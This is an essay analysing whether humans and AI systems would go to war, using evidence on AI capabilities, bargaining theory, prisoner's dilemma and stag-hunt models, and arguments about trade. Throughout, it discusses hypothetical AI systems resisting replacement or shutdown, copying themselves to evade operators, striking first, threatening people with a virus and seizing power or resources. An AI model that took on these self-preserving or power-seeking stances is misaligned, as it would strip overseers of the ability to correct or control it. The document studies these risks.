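Biology matters because an AI system, or a person using one, might try to make a dangerous virus. Language models already outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people with almost no laboratory experience. In the study, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best language models of the time, without their usual safety filters.

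Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The models may still have helped a little. The people who had them got further in most of the tasks, and a later analysis of the pooled data estimated that they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. But the uncertainty range for that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have given no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

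Very few beginners succeeded with or without AI, even though the language models contained far more knowledge than the beginners had. But the test measured how much AI helps people, so it can't show what an AI system could do with its own robots or with trained scientists working for it. The language models were also from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

Machines do well at physical tasks that mostly involve flying. In June 2022, a drone from the University of Zurich called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi. Both drones flew around gates that their designers knew about in advance, and nobody jammed their signals or shot at them. In Ukraine, where drones are jammed and shot at, human pilots have steered most attack drones, although some drones can finish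 an attack on their own after losing contact with the pilot.

War also involves a lot of physical work that races don't test, such as clearing rubble, repairing transformers and carrying wounded soldiers down stairs. People still do nearly all of it. An AI system at war with humans would need robots that could do this work or people willing to do it.

### Do people keep an edge in new situations?

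Many military thinkers believe that machines will be better at routine tasks but that people will still have better judgement when something unexpected happens. Some good evidence for this comes from the psychologist Gary Klein's studies of experienced firefighters, who can look at a burning building, recognise a pattern from earlier fires and settle on a plan within moments. If the plan fails, they quickly try another. A program that has learned only from past data may have no pattern to recognise in an unfamiliar situation.

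Gerras and Hill (2025), two professors at the US Army War College, think it is dangerous to believe that humans will keep their edge over machines. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argued that expert intuition is reliable only when the environment is fairly predictable and the expert gets a lot of practice and quick, clear feedback. Firefighters work in these conditions, but commanders rarely do, because wars are infrequent, their results are slow and confusing, and people who make bad decisions may not live to learn from them. Gerras and Hill also cite Paul Meehl, who found that simple statistical formulas predicted patients' outcomes at least as well as clinicians did.

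The case against relying on a commander's gut feeling is strong, but the case for relying on a machine's judgement is weaker. Meehl's formulas worked because there were many past patients whose outcomes were known, but there are no past wars between humans and AI from which to derive a formula. Gerras and Hill reply that AI systems increasingly learn from few examples, and that a machine can survive its mistakes more easily than a soldier can. But surviving a mistake is of little use if it takes three years to recognise it.

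Recent results vary with the kind of work. The AI Security Institute saw the Astra systems do original research to get through the simulated network, which it had not seen AI systems do before. The Astra systems formed hypotheses, tested them and adapted when they met something unfamiliar. This is evidence against the view that machines can't deal with novelty. However, when METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

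The difference may be in how easily anyone can check the answer. A system that attacks a computer gets a clear result in seconds, so it can try a thousand strange ideas and keep the one that works. Nobody can check a new research direction that quickly, which also makes it harder to train a system for such work, because training depends on rewarding good answers. In a war, it is easy to check whether a drone hit its target but hard to check whether an ally is about to change sides.

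People are probably still better than machines at judging new situations where the results are slow or disputed. But the evidence for this comes from research work, and Kahneman's conditions suggest that human judgement is also at its worst in war. If people and machines both judge badly there, being better than a machine might not be much of an advantage.

Another reason for hope is that a machine can be better than every human in ordinary play and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far better than any human professional. He slowly encircled the program's stones, a threat that most human players would have seen but KataGo failed to detect. But Pelrine didn't discover this strategy himself. Researchers had trained another program to find it by playing against KataGo over and over,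 and an AI system at war would be unlikely to give its enemies that much practice.

### Why there is no single ranking

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Ability was growing exponentially in other fields too, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the same system might manage a task of many hours in one field and fail at a task of a few minutes in another. The abilities that matter in a conflict are just as uneven:

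| Ability | Who is ahead | Evidence | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Machines | Deep Blue in 1997, AlphaGo in 2016 | Unequal forces, allies, disputed goals |
| Long computing tasks | Unclear; machines are faster but often fail | 12 hours at 50% reliability, 70 minutes at 80% (Metavert) | Opponents, shortages, costly mistakes |
| Computer intrusion | Machines on cost; unclear on skill | 23 successes in 23 completed runs (Mathur) | Active defenders, expert human attackers |
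| Persuasion by text | Machines | 4.6 points ahead of elite debaters (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Speech, existing trust, high stakes |
| Crisis strategy | Unknown | 21 games between AI systems (Payne) | Human players |
| Forecasting | Humans, narrowly, in October 2025 | Brier scores of 0.081 and 0.101 | Enemies who try to mislead |
| Laboratory biology | Humans, at the bench | No significant help to novices (Hong and colleagues) | Newer AI systems, trained users |
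| Flying small drones | Machines, on a known course | Races in 2022 and 2025 | Jamming, gunfire, unknown ground |
| Open-ended judgement | Humans | No useful test designs (Newsroom America) | Decisions in war |

We can't get a single answer from this table without deciding how much each ability matters, which depends on the conflict. The machines' advantages in hacking and persuasion would matter a lot in a contest to shut down banks and win over the public, but much less in a contest over who could keep a city supplied with water through a winter.

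The weakest ability can matter more than the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system's plan works only if four independent steps all succeed. The system has a 95 per cent chance of breaking into a network, a 90 per cent chance of persuading the staff to stay away, an 80 per cent chance of predicting the government's response and a 10 per cent chance of keeping the power station running with robots. The plan's chance of success is about 7 per cent. Perfecting the first three steps would raise it only to 10 per cent, while robots that succeeded half the time would raise it to 34 per cent.

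But an AI system that was very good at persuasion might not need the robots, because it could persuade the staff to keep working for it. So we can't assume that an AI system's weakest ability will limit what it can do. People might also make up for being slow at finding flaws in software by disconnecting the most important computers from the internet.

The table also goes out of date quickly. In April 2026, an AI system completed a weakly defended network for the first time, and by December two systems had completed a much harder one. Someone still relying on the April results in December would have underestimated the machines, while someone who assumed that every ability was improving as fast as hacking would have overestimated them. Two well-informed governments, or a government and an AI system, could therefore look at the same evidence and each expect to win, which is a standard explanation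 for why wars start.

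## Why would humans and AI systems fight instead of making a deal?

Expecting to win is not a good enough reason to fight, because even the winner of a war loses something. If both sides know roughly how a war would end, they could agree to a similar outcome without fighting and keep what the war would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that most theories about the causes of war explain why a leader might think a war worth the losses, but not why the two sides can't find a settlement that both would prefer.

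Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this idea to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are about as powerful as people. He thinks there is a significant chance that such systems and humanity would go to war, even if both sides acted rationally.

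### What both sides would accept

Suppose humans and an AI system both want some resources, such as all the world's electricity. Call the total 1. Let p be the AI's chance of winning a war, and d the share of the resources that a war would destroy. The winner takes the rest. On average, a war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans.

Neither side will accept less from a deal than it expects from a war. The AI's share under a deal, x, can therefore lie anywhere in this range:

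p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

Political scientists call this the bargaining range. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, a war is worth 0.4 to each side, so both would prefer any deal that gave the AI between 40 and 60 per cent. The range moves as the AI's chance of winning changes, but its width is always d, the share that the two sides save by not fighting:

| AI's chance of winning | Least the AI would accept | Most that humans would give it |
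|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 28% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 72% | 92% |

In this model, a more competent AI gets better terms, but its competence gives neither side a reason to fight. Humans facing an AI that would win nine wars out of ten should give up most of the electricity, even if they resent it. This is a problem for the view that a conflict with AI would be a war decided by competence, because if both sides could see who would win, they would have no need to fight.

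The model assumes that both sides would rather have half of the resources for certain than an even chance of getting all or none of them. Fearon thinks this is true of nearly all political leaders, with Hitler a possible exception, but it might not be true of an AI. Suppose a system's only goal is to finish a calculation that needs 70 per cent of the world's electricity. Half would be useless to it, so it would rather gamble on a war than accept an even split.

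The resources also have to be divisible. Fearon's example of an indivisible good is the Spanish throne, which two princes can't both hold. He doesn't think indivisibility explains many wars, because one side can usually compensate the other with money or concessions on something else.

### Disagreeing about who would win

The bargaining range can vanish if the two sides disagree about p. Let a be the AI's estimate of its chance of winning, and h the humans' estimate of the same thing. The AI wants at least a(1 − d), and humans will give it at most 1 − (1 − h)(1 − d). No deal satisfies both if

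a − h > d/(1 − d)

With d at 0.2, the limit is 0.25. If the AI thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and humans think it has a 40 per cent chance, the gap of 0.3 is over the limit. The AI will want at least 56 per cent of the resources and humans will offer at most 52 per cent, so no deal is acceptable to both. Different estimates rule out a deal only when they come from overconfidence. If each side thought the other would probably win, more deals would be acceptable to both.

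The more a war would destroy, the more the two sides can disagree about who would win and still reach a deal. If it would destroy half of everything, even two sides that were both certain of victory would do no better by fighting than by splitting everything evenly.

Fearon doesn't think disagreement is a full explanation, because rational leaders could share what they know and should then arrive at the same estimate. But each side gets better terms by looking stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Telling the truth can also give away a military advantage. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its army had improved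 more than most Europeans realised. If the Japanese had said so, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

An AI might have the same difficulty. Suppose a system had found a way to shut down a country's banks. It could prove this by describing the flaw in their software, but then engineers would fix the flaw. Humans who had hidden a way to cut the power to a data centre would also have to keep it secret.

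Goldstein gives many reasons to expect humans and AI systems to misjudge each other. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there are no earlier wars between humans and machines to learn from. Weapons that work on people, such as nerve gas, may do nothing to a computer. Developers also can't see in detail how their systems reach decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in situations that weren't covered in their training.

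These are reasons for uncertainty, which Goldstein recognises is different from disagreement. Two sides that have no idea who would win might both guess that the chances are even, and then they could make a deal. He expects disagreement partly because AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people. That is possible, but language models learn from human writing, so they might well share our ways of estimating and even our mistakes. His point about human overconfidence is more convincing, because a government that thinks of AI as a docile product will put its own chance of winning close to 1 and may not realise there is anyone to bargain with.

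Fearon also gives a reason to doubt that negotiations would correct such mistakes. An enemy's refusal to back down is some evidence that it is stronger than it looked, but he writes that he knows of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances for this reason.

However, fighting shows each side how strong the other is. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) cites Fearon's later observation that after a few years of civil war, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. If disagreement about relative strength were the only cause of war, most wars should end fairly soon. A war with an AI could last longer if the AI kept improving, because each side's estimate would keep going out of date.

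### Deals that the AI could not be trusted to keep

Better information doesn't always prevent war. Powell points out that in the 1930s, Britain made concessions to Hitler while unsure what he wanted. By 1939, British leaders were much surer of his aims, and they fought because they had concluded that no concession they were willing to make would satisfy him. Powell thinks the best explanation of such cases is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but at least one can't trust the other to keep it.

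Goldstein's main example is a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning. Suppose the two sides bargain first over this decade's resources and then over the next decade's, with each pot worth 1. If they fight in the first round, the winner takes what is left of both pots. If they keep the peace, they bargain again in the second round, when the AI's chance of winning has risen from p₁ to p₂. Assume that the AI makes the offer in that round and gives humans just enough to stop them fighting, which is (1 − p₂)(1 − d).

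If humans attack in the first round, they can expect 2(1 − p₁)(1 − d). The best they can get from peace is all of the first pot and the AI's offer from the second. They will therefore attack if

2(1 − p₁)(1 − d) > 1 + (1 − p₂)(1 − d)

Suppose humans and an AI divide resources worth 1 in each of two rounds. The AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war now, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources in both rounds. Attacking now is then worth 1.44 to humans. If the AI's chance will rise to 60 per cent by the second round, peace is worth at most 1.32 to humans, so they attack. A war now is worth 0.16 to the AI, so it would willingly promise to take no more than 0.5 in the second round. Humans would then have 1.5, and both sides would be better off than if they fought. But in the second round the AI would be strong enough to demand 0.68, and nothing would make it keep its promise.

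Rearranging the inequality shows that humans attack if p₂ is greater than 2p₁ + d/(1 − d). With d at 0.2, this gives the following results:

| AI's chance of winning now | Humans attack if its later chance will exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 40% | They never attack |

In the second row, humans start a war with an AI that is very weak and that they expect to stay weaker than them. They attack because they fear the peace they would have to accept once the AI had grown stronger, not because they expect it to attack them later. Fearon says the same of declining states in general. Samuel Butler demanded a war against machines for much the same reason. Goldstein adds that an AI might see such an attack coming and strike first.

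The result in the last row of the table depends on the model having only two rounds. Powell's version has no final round, so the declining side has much more to lose from waiting. If the declining side makes the offers and both sides care nearly as much about the future as about the present, war breaks out once the other side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d), whatever that chance was to begin with. With d at 0.2, humans would fight an AI whose chance of winning was about to rise from 50 to 80 per cent.

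For a rise in the AI's chance of winning to lead to war, it has to happen quickly, between one round of bargaining and the next. If that chance rose by only a percentage point a year, humans would lose a little in each new deal but never enough at once to be worth a war, and they might end up with almost nothing without ever fighting.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power. The first is that developers can predict that more data and computing power will improve their systems, and they have a financial reason to keep adding both. This steady growth is the least dangerous of the three, because both sides can plan for it. The second is that systems sometimes acquire a new ability suddenly as they grow. The evidence for this is mixed, since other researchers have argued that many of these jumps come from tests that give no credit for partly correct answers. The third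 is that AI systems may become good at improving AI systems, so that each improvement speeds up the next. This is the most worrying, because their abilities could grow both quickly and by a large amount.

An AI's chance of winning a conflict depends on its power as well as its competence. An AI might become twice as good at research in a month and still rely on people for its electricity, so its chance of winning might rise much more slowly than its test scores. Both sides would then have more time to adjust.

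### Concessions that change who would win

A rising power can sometimes prevent an attack by giving up some of its growth. Fearon describes how European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, so that nobody had a reason to start a preventive war. An AI could similarly accept a limit on its computing power. Goldstein recommends that humans limit how quickly AI abilities grow and prevent AI systems from improving other AI systems.

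A deal is harder to make when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The islands alone weren't worth a war, but the Finns refused because they thought he would use them to press for more. The war that followed did serious harm to both countries. Goldstein thinks a dispute over an AI's right to improve itself would be hard to settle for the same reason. He sees no obvious compromise, because allowing a limited amount of self-improvement means allowing a limited shift in power.

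A compromise is still possible. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the states never fight, and the weaker one gives up land a little at a time. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds a lot. If fighting destroys a fixed share d of the benefits, Powell finds that the change in the odds has to be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain, and he doubts that many pieces of land are that valuable.

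Humans and AI systems might fight over an off switch because control of it is hard to divide. If humans can shut an AI down at any time, they will win almost any conflict with it, and they may not if the AI removes the switch. The two sides could still look for a compromise, such as a switch that works only with the agreement of several governments. But it is much easier to imagine a gradual deal about computing power than one about whether humans can turn the AI off.

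### Do rising powers usually cause wars?

The idea that power shifts cause wars goes back at least to the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. In 1958, the political scientist A. F. K. Organski developed it into power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a rising country that is unhappy with the existing order has nearly caught up with the leading one. Many people had assumed that equal powers would deter each other. Robert Gilpin argued in 1981 that a leading country's costs tend to grow faster than its income, and that a large war often settles who will make the rules next.

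Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) made the theory famous by identifying 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. The four that didn't include the Cold War and the rise of the United States past Britain.

Critics have good reasons to distrust the figure of 75 per cent. It rests on only sixteen cases, and historians disagree about which ones belong on the list. Allison includes the war between Japan and the United States, although Japan's economy in 1941 was less than a quarter the size of America's and was not about to overtake it. The historian Donald Kagan argued that even Athens had not been growing stronger in the years before the Peloponnesian War. In 2009, Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino found that one leading power had rarely overtaken another, and that these transitions were usually peaceful.

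The theory's supporters also disagree about who starts the war. In Organski's account, the challenger starts it because it wants a larger share than the existing order allows. In the bargaining model, the declining side more often starts it. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, which made them more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of a power shift probably makes war more likely in combination with other causes.

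The history is therefore weak evidence that humans and AI systems would fight. But all of Allison's rising powers were countries whose economies grew by a few per cent a year, which gave their rivals decades to respond. If an AI's chance of winning a war rose as quickly as some of its measured abilities have, power would shift much faster than in any of Allison's cases. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that faster shifts are more dangerous because the declining side has less time to find allies or reach an understanding.

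Organski's condition that the challenger must be unhappy with the existing order also matters. Britain had less reason to fear the United States because the two countries wanted many of the same things. Similarly, an AI with goals close to ours could become very powerful without giving us much reason to attack it, if we could tell what its goals were.

### Keeping a war limited

Most wars stop well short of what the two sides could do to each other. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought in Korea and left each other's territory alone. Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems would find it difficult to agree on limits like this. He represents the choice as a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans':

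| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **AI fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But a side that holds back while the other doesn't gets nothing, so with these payoffs, each will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

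The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with focal points, choices that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to notice them. For example, when several people are offered a prize if they all secretly write down the same positive number, most choose 1. In war, a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point. The sides don't need to negotiate over it, because everyone can see where the line is and whether someone has crossed it.

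Schelling also thought that a limit is more likely to last if both sides can cross it. A country that bombs its enemy's cities can expect the enemy to retaliate against its own. Goldstein argues that an AI might have no cities to lose, and no civilians either, since any copy of the system might be able to fight. The clearest case is a biological weapon, because an AI could threaten people with a virus but they couldn't threaten to infect it in return.

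Goldstein goes too far when he suggests that an AI may have nothing like territory. AI systems run on expensive computers in buildings that are easy to find and hard to move. He himself mentions a 1955 idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, in which each side publishes a list of what it would destroy in return for each thing the other side destroyed. Humans could threaten a particular data centre in return for each of their cities. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. The harder problem is that many data centres are in or near human cities, so destroying one could kill the people the threat was meant to protect.

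Fearon and Powell are sceptical of using stag hunts to explain why wars start. If both sides want the same outcome and only need to know that the other will cooperate, they can usually just talk. Goldstein uses the stag hunt to explain how a war would escalate once it had begun, so this objection doesn't apply to him directly. But humans and an AI would presumably be able to talk during the war too, since language models already use our languages.

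If both sides expected a war to have no limits, they would also have more reason to avoid one. In the bargaining model, a more destructive war has a larger d, which makes more deals possible. So a lack of focal points might make war with an AI less likely, but worse if it happened. War would become less likely only if both sides had something to lose. A virus that killed most people and left the data centres running would make war much worse for humans but not for the AI, so the AI would have no more reason than before to make a deal.

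### Striking before the other side does

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use a simpler model, in which the two sides don't bargain at all. Each can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it to have different goals. For the AI, it means anything that would permanently stop people from interfering. The payoffs, with the AI's first, are:

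| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Two rational players will therefore attack each other and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

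Salib and Goldstein think that current law puts humans and AI systems in this position. A company owns its AI system and has good reason to replace it with one whose goals are closer to the company's own. Being replaced would end the AI's chance of achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it resisted, the police and perhaps the army would take the company's side, so the AI would have to worry about the company and everyone who might help it. The company would get most of the benefit of replacing the system, but everyone would share the danger if the system fought back.

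The result depends on four assumptions about the payoffs:

- A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used.
- Attacking has costs, including the damage it does and the risk of losing.
- It is better to attack than to wait and be attacked.
- If both sides attack, they destroy more than if only one does.

Small changes to the numbers give a different game. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would do better to leave the other alone as long as the other did the same. If a war between two attackers gave each a negative payoff, a side that expected an attack would do better not to fight back. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation might be more like one of these games. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is the best-known model and the hardest to escape from. That difficulty makes it a good test of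 their proposal to give AI systems some legal rights, but it isn't evidence that humans and AI systems will face those payoffs.

A prisoner's dilemma is easier to escape if the players meet many times, since each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon describes an exception in which two gunslingers would each like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Expecting to meet many times doesn't help them, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate.

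The advantage of striking first has to be large to cause a war by itself. Powell calculates that no peace can hold if an AI's chance of winning when it attacks first exceeds its chance when humans attack first by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that war would destroy. If d is 0.2, the gap must exceed 25 percentage points, as it would if the AI had a 65 per cent chance of winning when it struck first and a 35 per cent chance when humans did. Fearon doubts that countries have often been in this position. Even the leaders of 1914, who believed strongly in attacking first, had lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

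Striking first might matter more with an AI. If its operators acted early enough, they could switch it off before it copied itself to computers they didn't control. After that, they might never find all the copies. An AI that knew this would have a strong reason to copy itself before anyone became suspicious.

Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, describes a situation in which humans and an AI are each vulnerable to the other, so the AI comes to see people as a threat and tries to eliminate them. He thinks most writers on AI risk have neglected this danger and worry instead about an AI that does harm while pursuing the goal it was given, like Hawking's engineer flooding the anthill. He concludes that looking for ways to keep an AI under control could cause the catastrophe that control is supposed to prevent.

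A threat to shut an AI down gives it a reason to fight, but the danger comes from control that might fail. An AI that people can reliably switch off has little to gain from attacking them. If people gave up trying to control it, they would be more vulnerable than before, and the AI would still face the risk that they would change their minds.

### When one side is much stronger

War becomes possible when any of three differences exceeds d/(1 − d): the gap between the two sides' estimates of p, the amount p is about to rise, or the change in p depending on who strikes first. In these cases, it doesn't matter whether p itself is high or low. So relative competence affects the risk of war mainly through how quickly it changes and how uncertain people are about it. We would be more likely to fight an AI that was worse than us but improving very quickly than one that everyone knew was slightly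 better than us at everything and would stay that way.

Bargaining theory applies only when the two sides are roughly equal. Goldstein excludes AI systems that are much weaker than humans, because they would pose little danger, and ones that are much stronger, because they would have no need to bargain. Salib and Goldstein make the same division. They count GPT-4 as a low-power system because its owners could turn it off at once, and define a high-power system as one that could reliably overpower humanity.

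The model breaks down because d, the share of resources a conflict would destroy, depends on how unequal the two sides are. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning, and a quick victory would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources, a deal could leave humans with between about 1 and 2 per cent. The AI would gain at most 1 per cent from a deal, so even a slight suspicion that humans might cause trouble later could outweigh the benefit. An attack would be quite likely, but it wouldn't be the large, sustained conflict that people imagine. If humans had the 99 per cent chance instead, they would switch the AI off.

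A war for supremacy therefore requires two sides that can seriously hurt each other, so the more competent side can't be sure of winning. A conflict would be less of a war the more clearly competence would decide its outcome.

It is hard to say how long humans and AI systems might be roughly equal. Salib and Goldstein expect this middle range to be very wide and to include most of the important systems for some time. They may be right, because AI abilities are so uneven. But if AI systems became able to run their own power stations and chip factories soon after they became able to resist being switched off, war might be possible for only a few years, and humans would have to negotiate any lasting deal in that time.

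## Would far more capable machines gain anything by leaving humans alone?

Matthew Barnett, of the start-up Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI systems, disagrees with the common assumption that an AI would defeat humanity if their goals conflicted and it could win with modest losses. People often assume this because they think an AI that could take everything would have no reason to settle for less.

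He points out that instead of attempting a takeover, the AI could work, trade and invest under the same laws as everyone else and become very rich. A system that wanted only paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. So even an easy takeover would have to be worth more to the AI than a peaceful career. War destroys things the AI could have used, and if the attempt failed, people would probably delete it.

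One objection is that humans might be too weak for these costs to matter. Barnett answers that the AI would then also gain little by removing us, since we would be no threat to it. Bargaining theory partly supports him, because the easier we are to conquer, the smaller the settlement we should accept to avoid a war, and the less the AI would have to give up. But an easy victory would probably also destroy little, so the AI would save little by making a deal.

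Barnett also expects AI systems to inherit our laws and customs and to have reasons to keep them. Retired people own a great deal and couldn't defend it by force, yet younger people don't band together to take it, partly because they expect to be old one day. AI systems become obsolete too, so each might oppose a rule that let newer systems rob older ones. But no AI system expects to become human, so AI systems could protect each other's property and still take ours, much as British settlers in Australia respected each other's land titles while taking Aboriginal land.

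Barnett doesn't claim that peace is certain. He has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 per cent, assuming AI transforms the economy this century.

### Trading with someone who is worse at everything

An AI would have more reason to keep the peace if humans could sell it something useful. Humans might be able to do this even if the AI were better at every job, because they could still have a comparative advantage in making something, which means they would give up less of other goods to make it than the AI would.

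Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 designs or carry out 10 inspections, and a human can do one of either. Each inspection costs the AI 10 designs it could have made instead, but it costs the human only one. The human therefore has a comparative advantage in inspections, and both sides gain from any price between 1 and 10 designs per inspection. At a price of 5, the results are:

| | Without trade | With trade |
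|---|---|---|
| AI, in 1 hour | 10 inspections | 10 inspections and 50 designs |
| Human, in 10 hours | 10 designs | 50 designs |

The AI gives the human 50 designs in exchange for 10 inspections, which saves it an hour in which it makes 100 designs. The human gets 50 designs for ten hours of work, instead of the 10 they could have made in that time.

If the AI became ten times better at designing but no better at inspecting, it would give up 100 designs for each inspection it did itself, so the human could ask for up to 100 designs in return for doing one. If it became ten times better at both, the most it would offer would stay at 10. Salib and Goldstein therefore think that trade could continue long after AI systems had overtaken humans at everything. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could repair its own computers by piloting robots, but that would take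 computing power away from finding primes, so it hires people to do the repairs and gives them the formula for a vaccine in return.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is because we can't explain a deal to ants, who might not be able to remember a promise anyway. People and AI systems, by contrast, can already talk to each other. Grace takes the doubters to be assuming that ants have nothing we couldn't take or do better ourselves ("Why negotiate when you can steal?"), which she thinks is broadly wrong. Ants could do useful work for us in spaces too small for people, and we would happily leave honey in the garden if they would stay out of the kitchen.

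Grace is probably right about ants, but being able to talk only makes a deal possible. One of the payments she suggests is not killing the ants. A colony that leaves the kitchen to avoid being poisoned gains from the arrangement, but it is also giving in to a threat. People who hired ants to inspect pipes would presumably stop once a tiny robot could do it for less.

Horses are a useful comparison because people could communicate with them well enough to work with them for thousands of years. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but about 3 million in 1960, after farmers had bought tractors. Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs and own property. Barnett thinks people could live comfortably on their investments and government support even if their work became worthless. But that would require AI systems to keep respecting human property after they no longer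 needed human work.

### Taking instead of buying

The example of designs and inspections assumes that neither side can take what the other has. The AI trades 50 designs for ten inspections because it can't get them for less. If it could force the human to do them by making a threat, and that meant producing only 5 fewer designs, threatening would be better for it than trading. Slave owners could also have a comparative advantage in some kinds of work and the people they enslaved in others. So comparative advantage might give a powerful AI a reason to keep people alive, but not a reason to pay them or leave them free.

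It doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on, either. Suppose a day's food costs 60 designs because AI systems are bidding for farmland for solar panels. A human who earns 50 designs a day will starve, although he is better off with the trade than without it.

Whether an AI would gain by hiring people depends on what it is short of. An AI can copy itself, so it isn't short of time the way a busy lawyer is, but it needs chips and electricity to run the copies. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI short of chips would gain by hiring people, who don't run on them. An AI short of energy might not, because keeping people alive takes energy too. If it could do the work with less energy than people would use, they write, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

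They add that a very capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips could become the scarce resource and human labour would be worth buying again. That is possible, but people would have to survive until the reactors were running.

### How much could humans bargain for?

If an AI is sure to win a conflict, the most humans can get from it is the resources it would use to remove them. If they demand more, the AI does better by fighting. This is a serious problem for Barnett's argument, because removing people may take fewer resources than they need to live. An AI might be able to spread a disease or destroy food supplies with far fewer resources than it would need to feed eight billion people.

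Barnett thinks people could live well on a very small share of a much richer world. In an economy 10,000 times the size of today's, 0.01 per cent would be worth as much as everything we now produce. But the economy would have to grow that much first, and people need land in the meantime. The same share of the world's land is about the size of Northern Ireland. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, everyone alive would fill nearly 5 per cent of the land outside Antarctica. Farms now take up about a third of all land. Better farming could reduce that, but probably not within a few years. So a deal that the AI preferred to war might still leave most people without enough to eat.

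Barnett's critics disagree about how much an AI would mind delay. Some argue that land and energy would matter most to it early on, while it was building the industry needed to expand into space, so using them to feed people would set it back. Others argue that the damage from a war would hardly matter, since 50 years of rebuilding would be trivial compared with controlling the resources of other planets and stars. These arguments can't both be true of the same AI, because one that minded delay would also mind a long war, and one that didn't could feed people for 50 years without losing much.

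If the AI would lose little with either option, a small extra reason could decide its choice. One such reason might be that humans who were harmless themselves could build another AI with different goals. The AI could prevent this without killing anyone, but it would have to control what people did with computers. That would be a form of supremacy, even if people kept their homes and savings.

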